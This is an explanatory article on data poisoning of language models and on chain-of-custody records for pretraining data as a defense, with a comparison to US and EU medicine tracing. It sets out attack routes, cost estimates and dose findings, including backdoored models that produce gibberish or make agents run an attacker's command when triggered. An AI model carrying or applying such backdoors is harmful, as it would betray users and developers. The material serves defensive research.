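# Chain of custody for pretraining data as a defense against poisoning

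## Pretraining data, poisoning and custody records

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Most of that corpus comes from the public web, so anyone can try to add text that will change what the finished model does. Security researchers call this data poisoning. One proposed defense, borrowed from the handling of evidence in criminal cases, is to keep a chain of custody for every document. This is a record, which others can later check, of where the document came from and everything that happened to it before it reached the model.

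### How a web page ends up in a model

Suppose the owner of a small gardening site publishes a page on pruning apple trees. The owner controls the text, but many sites also let visitors post comments that become part of the page.

Some weeks later a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, requests the page. The most likely one to matter is run by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives its archive away. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month. It cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crawler collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts that month, all within two weeks. The site owner can keep the crawler out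 with a robots.txt file, a public notice to automated visitors that Common Crawl's crawler obeys, but otherwise has little say in what happens next.

Common Crawl stores the server's response in an archive file that it says never changes afterwards. This file is the first fixed record of the page, but it shows only what the server sent to one visitor at one moment, and the owner may rewrite the page an hour later. The archived copy of a very long page may also be incomplete, because the crawler cuts off anything beyond about five megabytes (one megabyte before March 2025).

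Dataset builders decide what happens next, and commercial developers rarely describe it in detail. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models of the same name, describes how the web text was processed step by step. The team began with 104 Common Crawl releases and extracted the readable text from each page's code, except in releases that an earlier project, DCLM, had already processed. For those they used DCLM's text, so the pages passed through one more organisation between the archive and the model. The team then filtered the text using a blocklist of web addresses, limits on length, symbols and repetition, a list of common spam phrases, and a classifier that kept only English documents.

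Deduplication took three passes. The team removed exact copies, then grouped near-identical documents and kept the most recently crawled one from each group. Finally, they cut long passages that recurred across the corpus, wherever they appeared in a document. If the apple-tree page survives, it may be the fourth version the crawler saw, without its footer. The team then sorted the remaining documents into 480 bins by topic and estimated quality, and trained many small models to find out which proportions worked best. They drew the final training mix from these bins, repeating good documents and dropping poor ones.

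| Step | Who controls it | Web documents left in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Site owner, and visitors where the site lets them post | – |
| Crawling and storage | Crawler operator, here Common Crawl | – |
| Text extraction | Dataset maker | 252.6 billion |
| Filtering | Dataset maker | 38.8 billion |
| Deduplication | Dataset maker | 9.7 billion |
| Mixing | Model developer | 3.15 billion |

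About one document in eighty made it into the mix, counting repeat captures of the same page as separate documents. These documents supplied 76.1% of the training tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. The rest came from academic PDFs, program code and a few smaller sources, in some cases indirectly. The team took its scientific preprints from the dataset Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from another dataset, RedPajama. Even in a project this open, the custody record is weak at the last step, because the released training mix is, by the team's own note, a reconstruction of the data that the training run sampled.

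*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) divides control in much the same way. Site owners decide whether outsiders can post, crawler operators decide what enters the archive, and model developers decide what survives curation. At the Allen Institute, one team both made the dataset and trained the model. Elsewhere, a developer may download a finished dataset from strangers. Few parties in this chain deal with anyone beyond the next one, so site owners and model developers rarely have any contact.

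### Poison, triggers and backdoors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) glossary defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. One possible result is a backdoor, where the model behaves as the attacker chose, but only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute built a harmless example of poisoning. They planted documents in which an unusual keyword came just before a run of random words. Models trained on these documents wrote normally until the keyword appeared in a prompt, then produced gibberish. In this setup, 250 planted documents were enough at every model size the researchers tried. A developer who tests such a model without knowing the keyword has almost no chance of noticing the problem.

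Poison can also work without a trigger. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over its rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus, and their models shifted toward the favoured company. Such text is hard to filter out by reading it because it looks like ordinary opinion. NIST acknowledges that finding poisoned data in a large corpus "may be very difficult". Custody records are appealing largely because they give a developer something to check other than the text.

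### Hashes, signatures and custody

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from the entire contents of a file. Moving one comma on the apple-tree page changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash. The provider of a dataset publishes its hashes, and whoever downloads the data recomputes them and compares. NIST describes this as a basic integrity check for data from the web. The check fails if an attacker can replace both the file and the hash published beside it.

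A digital signature deals with that. The signer holds two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. The signer uses the private key to produce a code for a particular file, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the code belongs to that file and that key. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, signers also cannot later deny having signed. Strictly, the signature only ties a file to a key. Someone else has to vouch that the key belongs to a particular person or company, and a thief who has the private key can sign as well as its owner can.

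Provenance is any information about where data came from and how it changed. Even a note that reads "Common Crawl, 2024" is provenance, though it has little use. A chain of custody is stricter. NIST's *chain of custody* entry, which concerns evidence, describes a process that documents each person who handled an item and the date, time and purpose of each transfer. For training data, a comparable record at each hand-over would contain the hashes of the input and output and a description of the operation. It needs both hashes because legitimate processing changes the bytes. After text extraction, for example, a web page no longer matches the hash of its archived copy, so an auditor who compared only the archived copies with the final corpus would conclude that somebody had tampered with every document.

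### Same bytes, known publisher, harmless text

A developer who holds the apple-tree page and its records might want to know whether these are the bytes the crawler collected, who published them, and whether they are harmless. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another, and the case for custody records is very different for each.

Custody records are good at showing whether the bytes have changed. If the crawler operator hashes the page on arrival and every later handler records its own step, any change outside those steps shows up as a mismatch, and a computer can run the comparison over billions of documents. But in NIST's *Chain Of Custody* entry, from a lexicon for forensic science, the record starts only at an item's "point of collection". For a web page that is the moment of crawling, so anything an attacker put on the page before then counts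 as original.

It is harder to establish who published the page, and custody records only sometimes do so. A record that includes a web address shows where the crawler got its copy, but not who wrote the text or whether the site still belongs to the people who gave it its reputation. NIST notes that attackers can buy the domains behind addresses on a dataset's list and replace the content. A signature from the site owner would help where one exists, but even then, a page with a comment section has more than one publisher. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a Common Crawl release.

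No entry in a custody record directly establishes that the text is harmless. Suppose the gardener signs the page, the crawler operator hashes it and every later step checks out, but a visitor's comment on the page contains the planted keyword. All the records are genuine, and the poison is still in the corpus. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guide from US, Australian, New Zealand and British security agencies, recommends signed, append-only provenance logs for AI data. In its passage on signed metadata for media files, it also repeats a caution that metadata alone does not show whether the content is true. The guide advises organisations that use third-party data to ask for a certificate that the data is free of known compromised data, which would not cover poison that nobody has found yet. Custody records can help indirectly. A developer can use them to prefer some publishers over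 others or, after finding one poisoned page, to look up everything else from the same source.

### The proposal of 2021

In 2021 Stokes, England and Kane, all at Microsoft, combined these pieces into a defense against poisoning in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. Baracaldo and colleagues had proposed provenance for that purpose in 2017 and 2018, but without hashes. The Microsoft team adapted AMP, a system publishers can use to authenticate images, video and audio, for machine learning and called the result VAMP.

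In VAMP, the maker of a dataset hashes it, whole or in chunks, lists the hashes and a description of the data in a file called a manifest, and signs the manifest. The manifest or its hash then goes into a ledger, a public log whose past entries nobody can alter. The ledger also preserves the order in which manifests appeared. A signature alone can't reliably establish that order, because a dishonest signer can set a computer's clock to any date. Before training, the developer checks the signatures and recomputes the hashes. When somebody derives a new dataset or model from an old one, the new manifest points to the old manifest, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to its sources.

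Stokes and colleagues designed for two attackers, an insider who alters a dataset and an intruder who changes it as it crosses a network. The design looks sound against both. In pretraining on web text, however, the attacker acts before the first manifest is created, so a valid signature covers the poison along with the rest of the data. Stokes and colleagues also expect signers to be fairly easy to identify because datasets and models are far less common than the photographs and videos online. That is reasonable for dataset makers, but not for the 40.2 million hosts in a single month's crawl. The paper includes a design and an implementation but no trial against an actual poisoning attack, so evidence of how well such a system works has to come from elsewhere.

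Medicine tracing is a good source of evidence on how well custody checks work. The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 and the EU Falsified Medicines Directive of 2011 require these checks on prescription medicines across whole national markets, and criminals make money by getting past them. Both laws have been in operation long enough for there to be records of what the checks cost, where they have gaps and how they have been forged.

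## How poisoned text reaches a training corpus, and how much is enough

A custody record begins when somebody collects a page, so how likely it is to expose a poisoning attack depends largely on when the attacker acts. An attacker can change a page after a dataset maker has listed it, edit a public source just before a scheduled copy, or post text on a live page and wait for a crawler to collect it. How much text the attacker needs is harder to say, partly because researchers have planted different behaviors and measured the amount of poisoned text in different units.

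### Swapping the content behind a listed address

Some image datasets, such as LAION-400M and COYO-700M, contain a web address and a caption for each image instead of the image itself. Developers download the images from the original sites, sometimes years later. By then an attacker may have bought a listed domain and replaced its content, as NIST warns. This can be cheap because domain names lapse when their owners stop paying. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this attack in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and called it split-view poisoning because the dataset maker and the developer see different content.

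The researchers estimated that controlling 0.01% of either dataset would cost $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. New datasets have the same problem. When COYO-700M was released during the study, 0.1% of its pictures were already on lapsed domains that were for sale for under $1,000 in total, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year. The researchers bought some lapsed domains, answered every request for a picture with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack, and found none.

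Text models are less exposed to split-view poisoning because Common Crawl distributes the stored pages, so a developer who starts from its archive receives what the crawler saw, even if the domain has since changed hands. The new owner of a lapsed domain can still post poisoned pages and wait for the next monthly crawl, but that is poisoning at the source, and the archive will record those pages accurately. Split-view poisoning is also the easiest of these attacks to detect, because substituted content will not match a hash published with the URL list.

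### Editing just before a snapshot

Volunteers undo about half of the bad edits on English Wikipedia within five minutes and about 90% within a day. But model developers train on complete copies that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule, not on the live site. An edit that is online when a copy is made stays in that copy, even if a volunteer removes it from the site ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call attacks that exploit this schedule "frontrunning".

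They estimated from eighteen months of edit history that an attacker could get changes to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. Their estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those languages were easier to poison than English. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that limits on editing speed and bans on offenders would keep a real attacker below these figures.

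Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, according to Graf and colleagues. A few percent of Wikipedia is therefore a tiny share of a modern corpus. But English Wikipedia has several million articles, so even a hundredth of the estimated 6.5% would be thousands of documents.

Hashes do not help here, because the snapshot is a true copy of what the site showed at that moment. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding snapshots back until editors have had time to review recent changes.

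### Posting on other people's pages

An attacker who posts at the source does not need a lapsed domain or a timetable. Graf and colleagues estimated how much of this text would reach a training corpus if the attacker posted it in comment sections, like the one on the apple-tree page. They scanned 181,857 pages in Common Crawl's December 2025 release and put the share with comment sections at 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they posted nothing. Instead, they replaced visitors' comments on stored pages with their own short question-and-answer texts, then ran the pages through the kind of extraction and filtering that produced Dolma 3.

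Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters were harsher. Rules on length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, the English-language test 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% survived all three. For a page picked at random from the crawl, the chance of carrying planted text into the corpus is the product of the three stages:

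0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The filters mostly removed pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. Of the pages with their natural comments, 7.2% survived, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference from pages with planted text significant. They also had a language model reword the planted text over several rounds to get it past the filters, but this brought no significant gain.

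Suppose the attacker needs 250 documents in the corpus, the number that was enough in the gibberish experiment. Dividing 250 by 0.0013 gives about 190,000 pages. Most of those have no comment section, so the attacker would have to visit them all but post on only about 6,500. Graf and colleagues consider that well within reach of automated posting.

The true number could be quite different. Only about 23% of the comment pages accept posts from people without an account, and if the attacker can use only those, the estimate rises from 190,000 to about 820,000. Spam filters and moderators, which the simulation left out, would raise it further. The planted comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If a backdoor depends on the amount of poisoned text rather than the number of documents, which neither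 team tested, the attacker would need more than thirty times as many comments.

Advertisements turned out not to be another way to get poisoned text into a corpus, even though advertisers can place content on many sites without the owners' direct approval. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the scripts that load ads. Among more than a million ad slots on 330,567 stored pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none held a text ad. The team then reloaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, as some other crawlers do. Most slots now filled, but usually with a separate page inside a frame, which browsers keep apart from the surrounding text. The little text that appeared in the page itself was either filler from Google or stray code. Ad networks isolate ads for their own reasons, so the protection this gives training data is accidental.

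### What later training removes

Poisoned text that reaches the corpus is useless to the attacker if later training erases its effect. Graf and colleagues tested this on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used the text favouring one company over its rival as the poison, and measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

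A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5% of the time, close to an even split. With poison making up 0.1% of the training tokens, the figure was 71.5%. The team then put both models through instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, and included no poison in that data. Afterward, the rate was 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one. The gap between them was less than 15% of its original size, compared with about 40% for the smallest model. When the planted text had no question-and-answer labels, no measurable effect remained in the largest model.

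This is fairly good news for a developer worried about slanted opinions, but it may not apply to backdoors. Instruction tuning on conversations about companies, recipes and so on can easily push a general preference back toward normal, but it is unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger, so nothing in it directly counteracts the planted response.

### A fixed count or a fixed share

Researchers used to measure the amount of poison as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, poisoning 0.1% of the training data was enough for three of four planted behaviors to survive post-training (instruction tuning and the other stages after pretraining). For the simplest behavior, producing gibberish, 0.001% was enough. But the experimenters trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a fixed share was also a fixed number of documents, and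 the results could not show which mattered.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the gibberish experiment by Anthropic and its British partners, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones more text, as developers do in practice. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, and the backdoor worked about equally well in both. With 100 documents, it did not work reliably at any size. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and again the number of poisoned documents determined whether the backdoor worked.

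A possible explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text around the poison. The pattern also held for a second behavior, in which the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In that test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether either behavior survives post-training.

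In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted documents in the pretraining data that associated a trigger with something more dangerous, a command that would give the attacker control of the computer it ran on. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and turned each into a command-line agent, a program that carries out a user's requests by running commands on a computer. All post-training used clean data, starting with example conversations, followed by pairs of better and worse answers, and then practice tasks with automatic scoring.

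With 0.1% poison, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. On a single try, the rate was 50.9%. The higher figure matters more to an attacker who can reach many users over many sessions, while the lower one is closer to the risk in any one session. The rate over 32 tries rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command, and they scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

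These figures are for a trigger made of ordinary text that could easily appear in a user's request. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%. Hu and colleagues used the rare string to test smaller doses, and the effect nearly vanished. At 0.0005%, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, and on none when the trigger was absent. At 0.01%, a dose twenty times as large, the rate was only 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the higher rate at the lower dose to chance. The backdoor apparently survived at the lowest dose, but an attacker could hardly have relied on it.

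Converting the doses into tokens of one 100-billion-token corpus makes them easier to compare:

| Planted behavior | Share of tokens | Tokens out of 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's command, 92.7% success in 32 tries (Hu and colleagues) | 0.1% | 100 million |
| Gibberish that survives post-training (*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*) | 0.001% | 1 million |
| Attacker's command, 1.4% success in 32 tries, rare trigger (Hu and colleagues) | 0.0005% | 500,000 |
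| Gibberish before post-training, 250 documents (Souly and colleagues) | 0.00042% | 420,000 |

The two bottom rows have similar token counts but very different document counts. The 500,000 tokens in Hu and colleagues' smallest successful dose came from 2,500 short documents of about 200 tokens each. They also tried 250 documents, which failed at every model size. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result of Souly and colleagues, because 250 of these short documents contain only about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the poisoned tokens used to train the gibberish models, and the behavior was harder to teach. It is still unknown whether a fixed number of documents is also enough to teach a harmful behavior that survives post-training.

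### What each kind of dose means for a defender

Poisoning would be much easier to defend against if it required a fixed share of the corpus rather than a fixed number of documents. If one document in a thousand were poisoned, a reviewer who could recognise the poison would have a 95% chance of finding at least one example in a random sample of 3,000 documents. If 250 of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's training mix were poisoned, the reviewer would need a sample of about 38 million for the same chance.

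Diluting the poison with clean text can also help if an attack needs a fixed share of the corpus, but not if it needs a fixed number of documents. In that case, adding text from more sources only gives the attacker more places to post. Filtering also has to be very thorough. If an attacker needs 250 documents to get through and plants 10,000, a filter has to remove more than 97.5% of them, and if the attacker plants 100,000, it has to remove more than 99.75%. The developer therefore needs to limit how many documents an unknown outsider can contribute, which requires knowing where documents come from.

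Large doses are harder to hide. The 0.1% dose in the agent experiment took about half a million documents. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues measured for comments, an attacker would have to try some 380 million pages to get that many into a corpus, more than a sixth of what Common Crawl collects in a month. The attacker could instead publish everything on one private website, and *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* points out that anyone can put a billion tokens of arbitrary text online. But half a million documents with the same odd content would then share one address, and a record of sources would make them easy to find and remove together. A few hundred documents scattered over a few hundred unrelated sites would leave no such pattern.

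Hu and colleagues argue that a developer should treat the provenance of pretraining data as part of an agent's security, but they do not expect this to be enough. Since nobody can guarantee clean data, they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, for instance by asking a person to confirm risky ones.

### Poison that does not contain the behavior

In the experiments described so far, the planted text contained or described what the model was supposed to learn, so someone who came across a document with a strange keyword and a page of gibberish would have a clue. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoning can work without such a clue. The researchers chose a secret prompt and a secret response, neither of which appeared in the training corpus, and computed other texts that would change a model's parameters in nearly the same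 direction as training on the secret itself. Models trained on a corpus with less than 0.005% of such text (under 5 million tokens out of 100 billion) learned the association. Given the secret prompt, a 1.4-billion-parameter model ranked the words of the secret response among its most likely continuations far more often than chance could explain.

The team intended the method for dataset owners, who could add such text before publishing their data and later check whether somebody's model had trained on it. The method would work just as well for an attacker. One obvious defense, searching the corpus for a suspected trigger or for the unwanted behavior, would find nothing.

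A serious weakness of the method, for now, is that the planted texts read like jumbled words. In the preprint of their paper, Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) reported that an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every one of them as low quality, so an ordinary filtering step would have removed them, though a reviewer who looked at one could not have told what it was for. The attacker also has to train a language model first to compute the texts, and in these experiments had to know how the target model splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make the planted text less conspicuous. If so, developers would have even more reason to judge a document by its source, because its content would reveal little about whether it was poisoned.

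### Beyond 13 billion parameters

The largest model in the experiments on fixed counts, agents and hidden associations had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues note that frontier models are orders of magnitude larger, and the effect of model size varied across these experiments. The gibberish backdoor worked equally well at every size, the agent backdoor grew stronger with size, and the preference for one company faded more thoroughly in larger models after instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, but say that confirming this would take far more computing power than they had. Anthropic says it is unclear whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would still be enough for larger models or more harmful behaviors.

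Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training in which they train frontier models on mostly high-quality text. These experiments also left out that stage, and its effect on poison is unknown. It could weaken a backdoor, as continued clean training did in the language-switching test.

None of the teams followed poison from a public page through a crawl and filters into a large finished model. Graf and colleagues measured how much planted text would get into a corpus, but they mixed poison directly into the data for their training runs. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues also started with poison already in the data. Starting there skips what may be the hardest step. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers has been getting text they control into a training corpus at all, more than the number of documents they could insert.

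## How medicines are traced in the United States and the European Union

A medicine counterfeiter, like someone trying to poison a corpus, has to get bad goods into a supply that other people trust. The United States and the European Union both try to keep counterfeits out through serialization, which gives every package its own number. They differ in who checks the number and when. The US system mainly records who sold a package to whom, while the EU system mainly checks the number when the package reaches the patient.

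### One bottle in the United States

Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA), a manufacturer that bottles blood-pressure tablets for the US market must print a product identifier on each bottle. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) overview *What do I need to know about supply chain security requirements*, the identifier consists of a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date, printed both as text and as a barcode. Each bottle has its own serial number but shares its lot number with the rest of its production run.

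Workers then pack the bottle into a case with its own number, and the manufacturer records which bottles went into which case. A wholesaler can scan the case and look up its contents without opening it. Under FDA's industry guidance *Enhanced Drug Distribution Security at the Package Level* (2024), the wholesaler should do this only if the original seal on the case is intact, and should treat the contents as suspect if the seal is broken.

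Every company that owns the bottle on its way to the patient must be an "authorized trading partner". Manufacturers register with FDA, while wholesalers and pharmacies generally need a state license. The DSCSA also directs FDA to write national standards for wholesalers that include background checks, inspections and a bond of up to $100,000, but a state license is enough until those standards take effect. FDA also applies the rule to small buyers. In December 2025 it inspected a Texas business that dispenses Botox, and the findings focused on the duties to deal only with authorized partners and to buy only packages that carry an identifier. According to JD Supra's *A Wrinkle in the Supply Chain*, these appear to be the first DSCSA-focused inspection findings against a dispenser.

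At each sale, the seller sends the buyer two electronic records. The transaction information lists the product, the quantity, the date, the names and addresses of both companies and, since November 2023, the identifier of every package. In the transaction statement, the seller declares that it is authorized, that it bought from an authorized company, and that it did not knowingly ship suspect goods or provide false information. The buyer may not accept the bottle without these records and must keep them for six years. FDA also expects the buyer to confirm that the records match the goods. FDA delayed enforcement of the newest requirements, and small pharmacies are exempt from some of them until November 2027 under FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*.

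Until November 2023, the seller also had to pass on a transaction history, usually called a pedigree, listing the earlier sales back to the manufacturer. The DSCSA ended that duty when package-level records became mandatory. Since then, nobody routinely sees the bottle's whole route. Each company keeps records of its own purchases and sales, and an investigator reconstructs the route by asking one company after another. Manufacturers and wholesalers generally have one business day to answer an official request, and pharmacies have two.

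The law would allow a central database, but FDA recommends that companies store their data separately, or in a few shared databases, so that each controls its own data. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (2025), which represents the state bodies that license pharmacies, estimates that companies trace about 4.5 billion packages a year and that each package changes hands about twice. Since buyer and seller both keep a copy of each record, six years of records come to roughly 100 billion entries.

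These records show who owned the bottle, but someone has to ask the manufacturer whether its number is real. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360eee–1*, which contains the text of the DSCSA, calls this verification and defines it narrowly, as determining whether the identifier on a package matches one assigned by the manufacturer or by a company that repackaged the product. Two events trigger verification.

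One reason to trace a medicine in the United States is a suspicion that it is illegitimate. If a pharmacist notices a misspelled label, for example, the pharmacy has to set the stock aside, review its transaction records, and verify at least three packages or 10% of them, whichever is more. The manufacturer normally has 24 hours to reply. *The Optimal Solution (2020)*, a report by technology companies that took part in an FDA pilot program, describes a routing service that finds the right manufacturer, forwards the pharmacy's question and returns the answer. If the investigation shows that the product is illegitimate, the pharmacy has to tell FDA and the companies it traded with within 24 hours.

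A pharmacy may return unsold bottles to its wholesaler, which has to verify the identifier on each sealed case or loose package before reselling it. The wholesaler also has to match the returned goods to its record of the original sale.

If neither event occurs, the bottle can reach a patient without anyone checking its number with the manufacturer. FDA's *Pharmacists* does not list a scan at dispensing among the pharmacy's duties, and the pharmacist does not have to give the patient any tracing data. *The Optimal Solution* includes a step in which the pharmacy marks the number as used, but the DSCSA does not require it.

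### One pack in the European Union

The EU's Falsified Medicines Directive (FMD) covers most prescription medicines. Its detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016), which took effect in most member states in February 2019. The code on an EU pack contains nearly the same information as the US identifier, sometimes with a national reimbursement number added. Manufacturers must generate serial numbers at random, so that a counterfeiter has less than a one in 10,000 chance of guessing one. Each pack also needs an anti-tampering device, such as a glued flap that tears when somebody opens the box.

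Before the pack goes on sale, the company responsible for marketing it uploads the code to the European Medicines Verification System (EMVS), a network of national databases connected by a central hub. If a pharmacist in Portugal scans a pack meant for Spain, the Portuguese database won't contain its number, so the hub passes the query to the Spanish database. Mjaanes (2025), who manages the organisation that runs the hub, says the network covers 31 countries, 1,400 pharmaceutical companies and 136,000 users, and handles about 10 billion packs a year. The number of packs is close to the number of web documents left in Olmo 3 after deduplication, so tracing on this scale is at least possible.

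Wholesalers check packs according to risk. They do not have to scan a pack that comes directly from the manufacturer, the company that markets it, or a wholesaler with a written contract to distribute it for that company. They must scan returned packs and packs from any other wholesaler, because past cases showed that falsified medicines were more likely to come in by these routes.

The main check happens at the pharmacy. The pharmacist inspects the seal and scans the code, and the software looks for an active code with the same product code and serial number. If it finds one, the pharmacist hands over the pack and decommissions the number, marking it as used so that later checks of it fail. A failed check sets off an alert, and the pharmacist may not supply a pack that seems falsified. To correct a mistake, the pharmacy can reactivate a number within ten days if the pack has not gone to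 a patient. Hospitals may scan packs earlier, for instance on delivery.

The European Commission calls this an end-to-end system because it relies on one action by the manufacturer and one by the pharmacist. If a pack travels through the manufacturer's own wholesaler, the EMVS may contain nothing between the upload and the final scan. It logs every operation on a code and the user who performed it, but it doesn't log sales, so it can't show who owned the pack along the way. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) acknowledges that the system does not show where packs are and was not designed to. Some manufacturers would like to turn it into a tracking system. Existing scans can also be hard to use in an investigation, because national authorities cannot immediately obtain the full log from other countries, although the rules entitle them to it.

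Some companies lawfully repackage medicines, for example to sell them in another country, and the original code may be lost. In the EU, the repackager must check the old seal and code. If it replaces the code, it must decommission the old one and upload the new one. The hub then links the old batch to the new batch. A US repackager must keep records that connect its own identifiers to the original manufacturer's. The nearest equivalent for training data is a record that links the hash of a page before text extraction to the hash of the extracted text.

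### What a passed check proves

In the United States, a successful verification proves only that the manufacturer assigned that number to some package. A counterfeit bottle with a number copied from a genuine one will also pass, possibly even after a pharmacy has dispensed the original, because nobody is required to mark the number as used. A complete set of transaction records proves only that the companies' accounts of their sales agree. The accounts may still be false, and a wholesaler that scanned only the sealed case may never have seen the bottle it recorded.

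In the EU, a passed scan proves that a company with access to the European Medicines Verification System uploaded the number and that nobody has decommissioned it yet. This makes copying a number much less useful to a counterfeiter, because only one pack can be dispensed with it if every pharmacy scans as it should. Many packs still leave pharmacies without a scan, however, and the software can't tell a genuine code from a perfect copy. If a pharmacist scans the counterfeit first, it passes, and the alert comes later, when another pharmacist scans the genuine pack.

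This is why the EU rules also require the seal. The code is meant to show that the pack came from the manufacturer, and the unbroken seal is meant to show that the contents did too. The seal's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to imitate or replace. The rules do not specify a design, and the European Commission concedes that this can make the seal less effective.

Neither system tests the tablets. If the factory used the wrong ingredient, the pack will still have a valid number, an intact seal and truthful sales records. For the same reason, custody records for pretraining data do not reveal poison that was on a web page before the crawler arrived.

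### Medicines and training data side by side

The roles in the two supply chains correspond roughly as follows:

| Medicine | Training data | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Publisher of a web page | Manufacturers need official permission |
| Package | Document | Handlers usually leave a package closed, but dataset makers alter documents |
| Serial number | Hash | A manufacturer assigns a serial number, while anyone can compute a hash from the text |
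| Wholesaler | Dataset host | A wholesaler gives up the goods it sells, while a host keeps its copy |
| Pharmacy | Model developer | A pharmacy dispenses packs one by one, while a developer combines all the documents in one model |

Hashes protect training data better than serial numbers protect medicines, because a hash is computed from the text itself. A serial number is not derived from the tablets, so a counterfeiter can print a real one on a box of fakes. If an attacker substitutes a different text, it will not match the original hash. A hash therefore serves as both the code and the seal, and it cannot be imitated the way a paper seal can.

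In an EU-style system for training data, dataset makers would record each document's hash in a registry, and developers would check the registry before extracting the text. This would stop split-view poisoning. In a US-style system, each handler would keep its own records, and if a document looked suspicious, the developer would trace it through those records to its source. The 2021 design by Stokes and colleagues combines the two approaches, using a public ledger as the registry and linked manifests for tracing.

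### Where the comparison breaks down

Medicine tracing starts with a limited group of participants. Regulators know the 1,400 companies that supply the EMVS, and can inspect their factories and withdraw their licenses. The millions of sites in a web crawl needed no permission to publish. If a registry of web documents accepted hashes from everyone, it would also accept the attacker's, and the poisoned page would pass the check. If it accepted hashes only from vetted publishers, a developer who relied on it would lose most of the web. The developer would also have to decide how to handle vetted sites that let visitors post.

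Another difference is that documents are often copied legitimately. Two medicine packs with the same serial number are a sign of fraud or error, and decommissioning works because each number should reach a patient only once. Two documents with the same hash are normal, because news sites reprint agency stories, software projects include the same license text, and Wikipedia's terms allow anyone to republish its articles. Marking a hash as used would therefore not help detect an attack. A document's route also matters less than a medicine's. A genuine medicine from an unlicensed seller may have spoiled in storage, but a copy of a document with the right hash is as good as the original, whoever supplied it.

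Medicine regulators can also check their tracing systems against the goods themselves. The U.S. Code requires a company that finds an illegitimate product to keep a sample for laboratory analysis if needed. A chemist can measure what is in a tablet even if its number is valid and its records are complete. FDA also supports adding chemical markers to pills to make counterfeits easier to recognize. Regulators can buy medicines, test them and count the fakes that got through. No comparably reliable test exists for a poisoned document, so developers cannot reliably count the ones that got through, which makes custody records for training data harder to evaluate.

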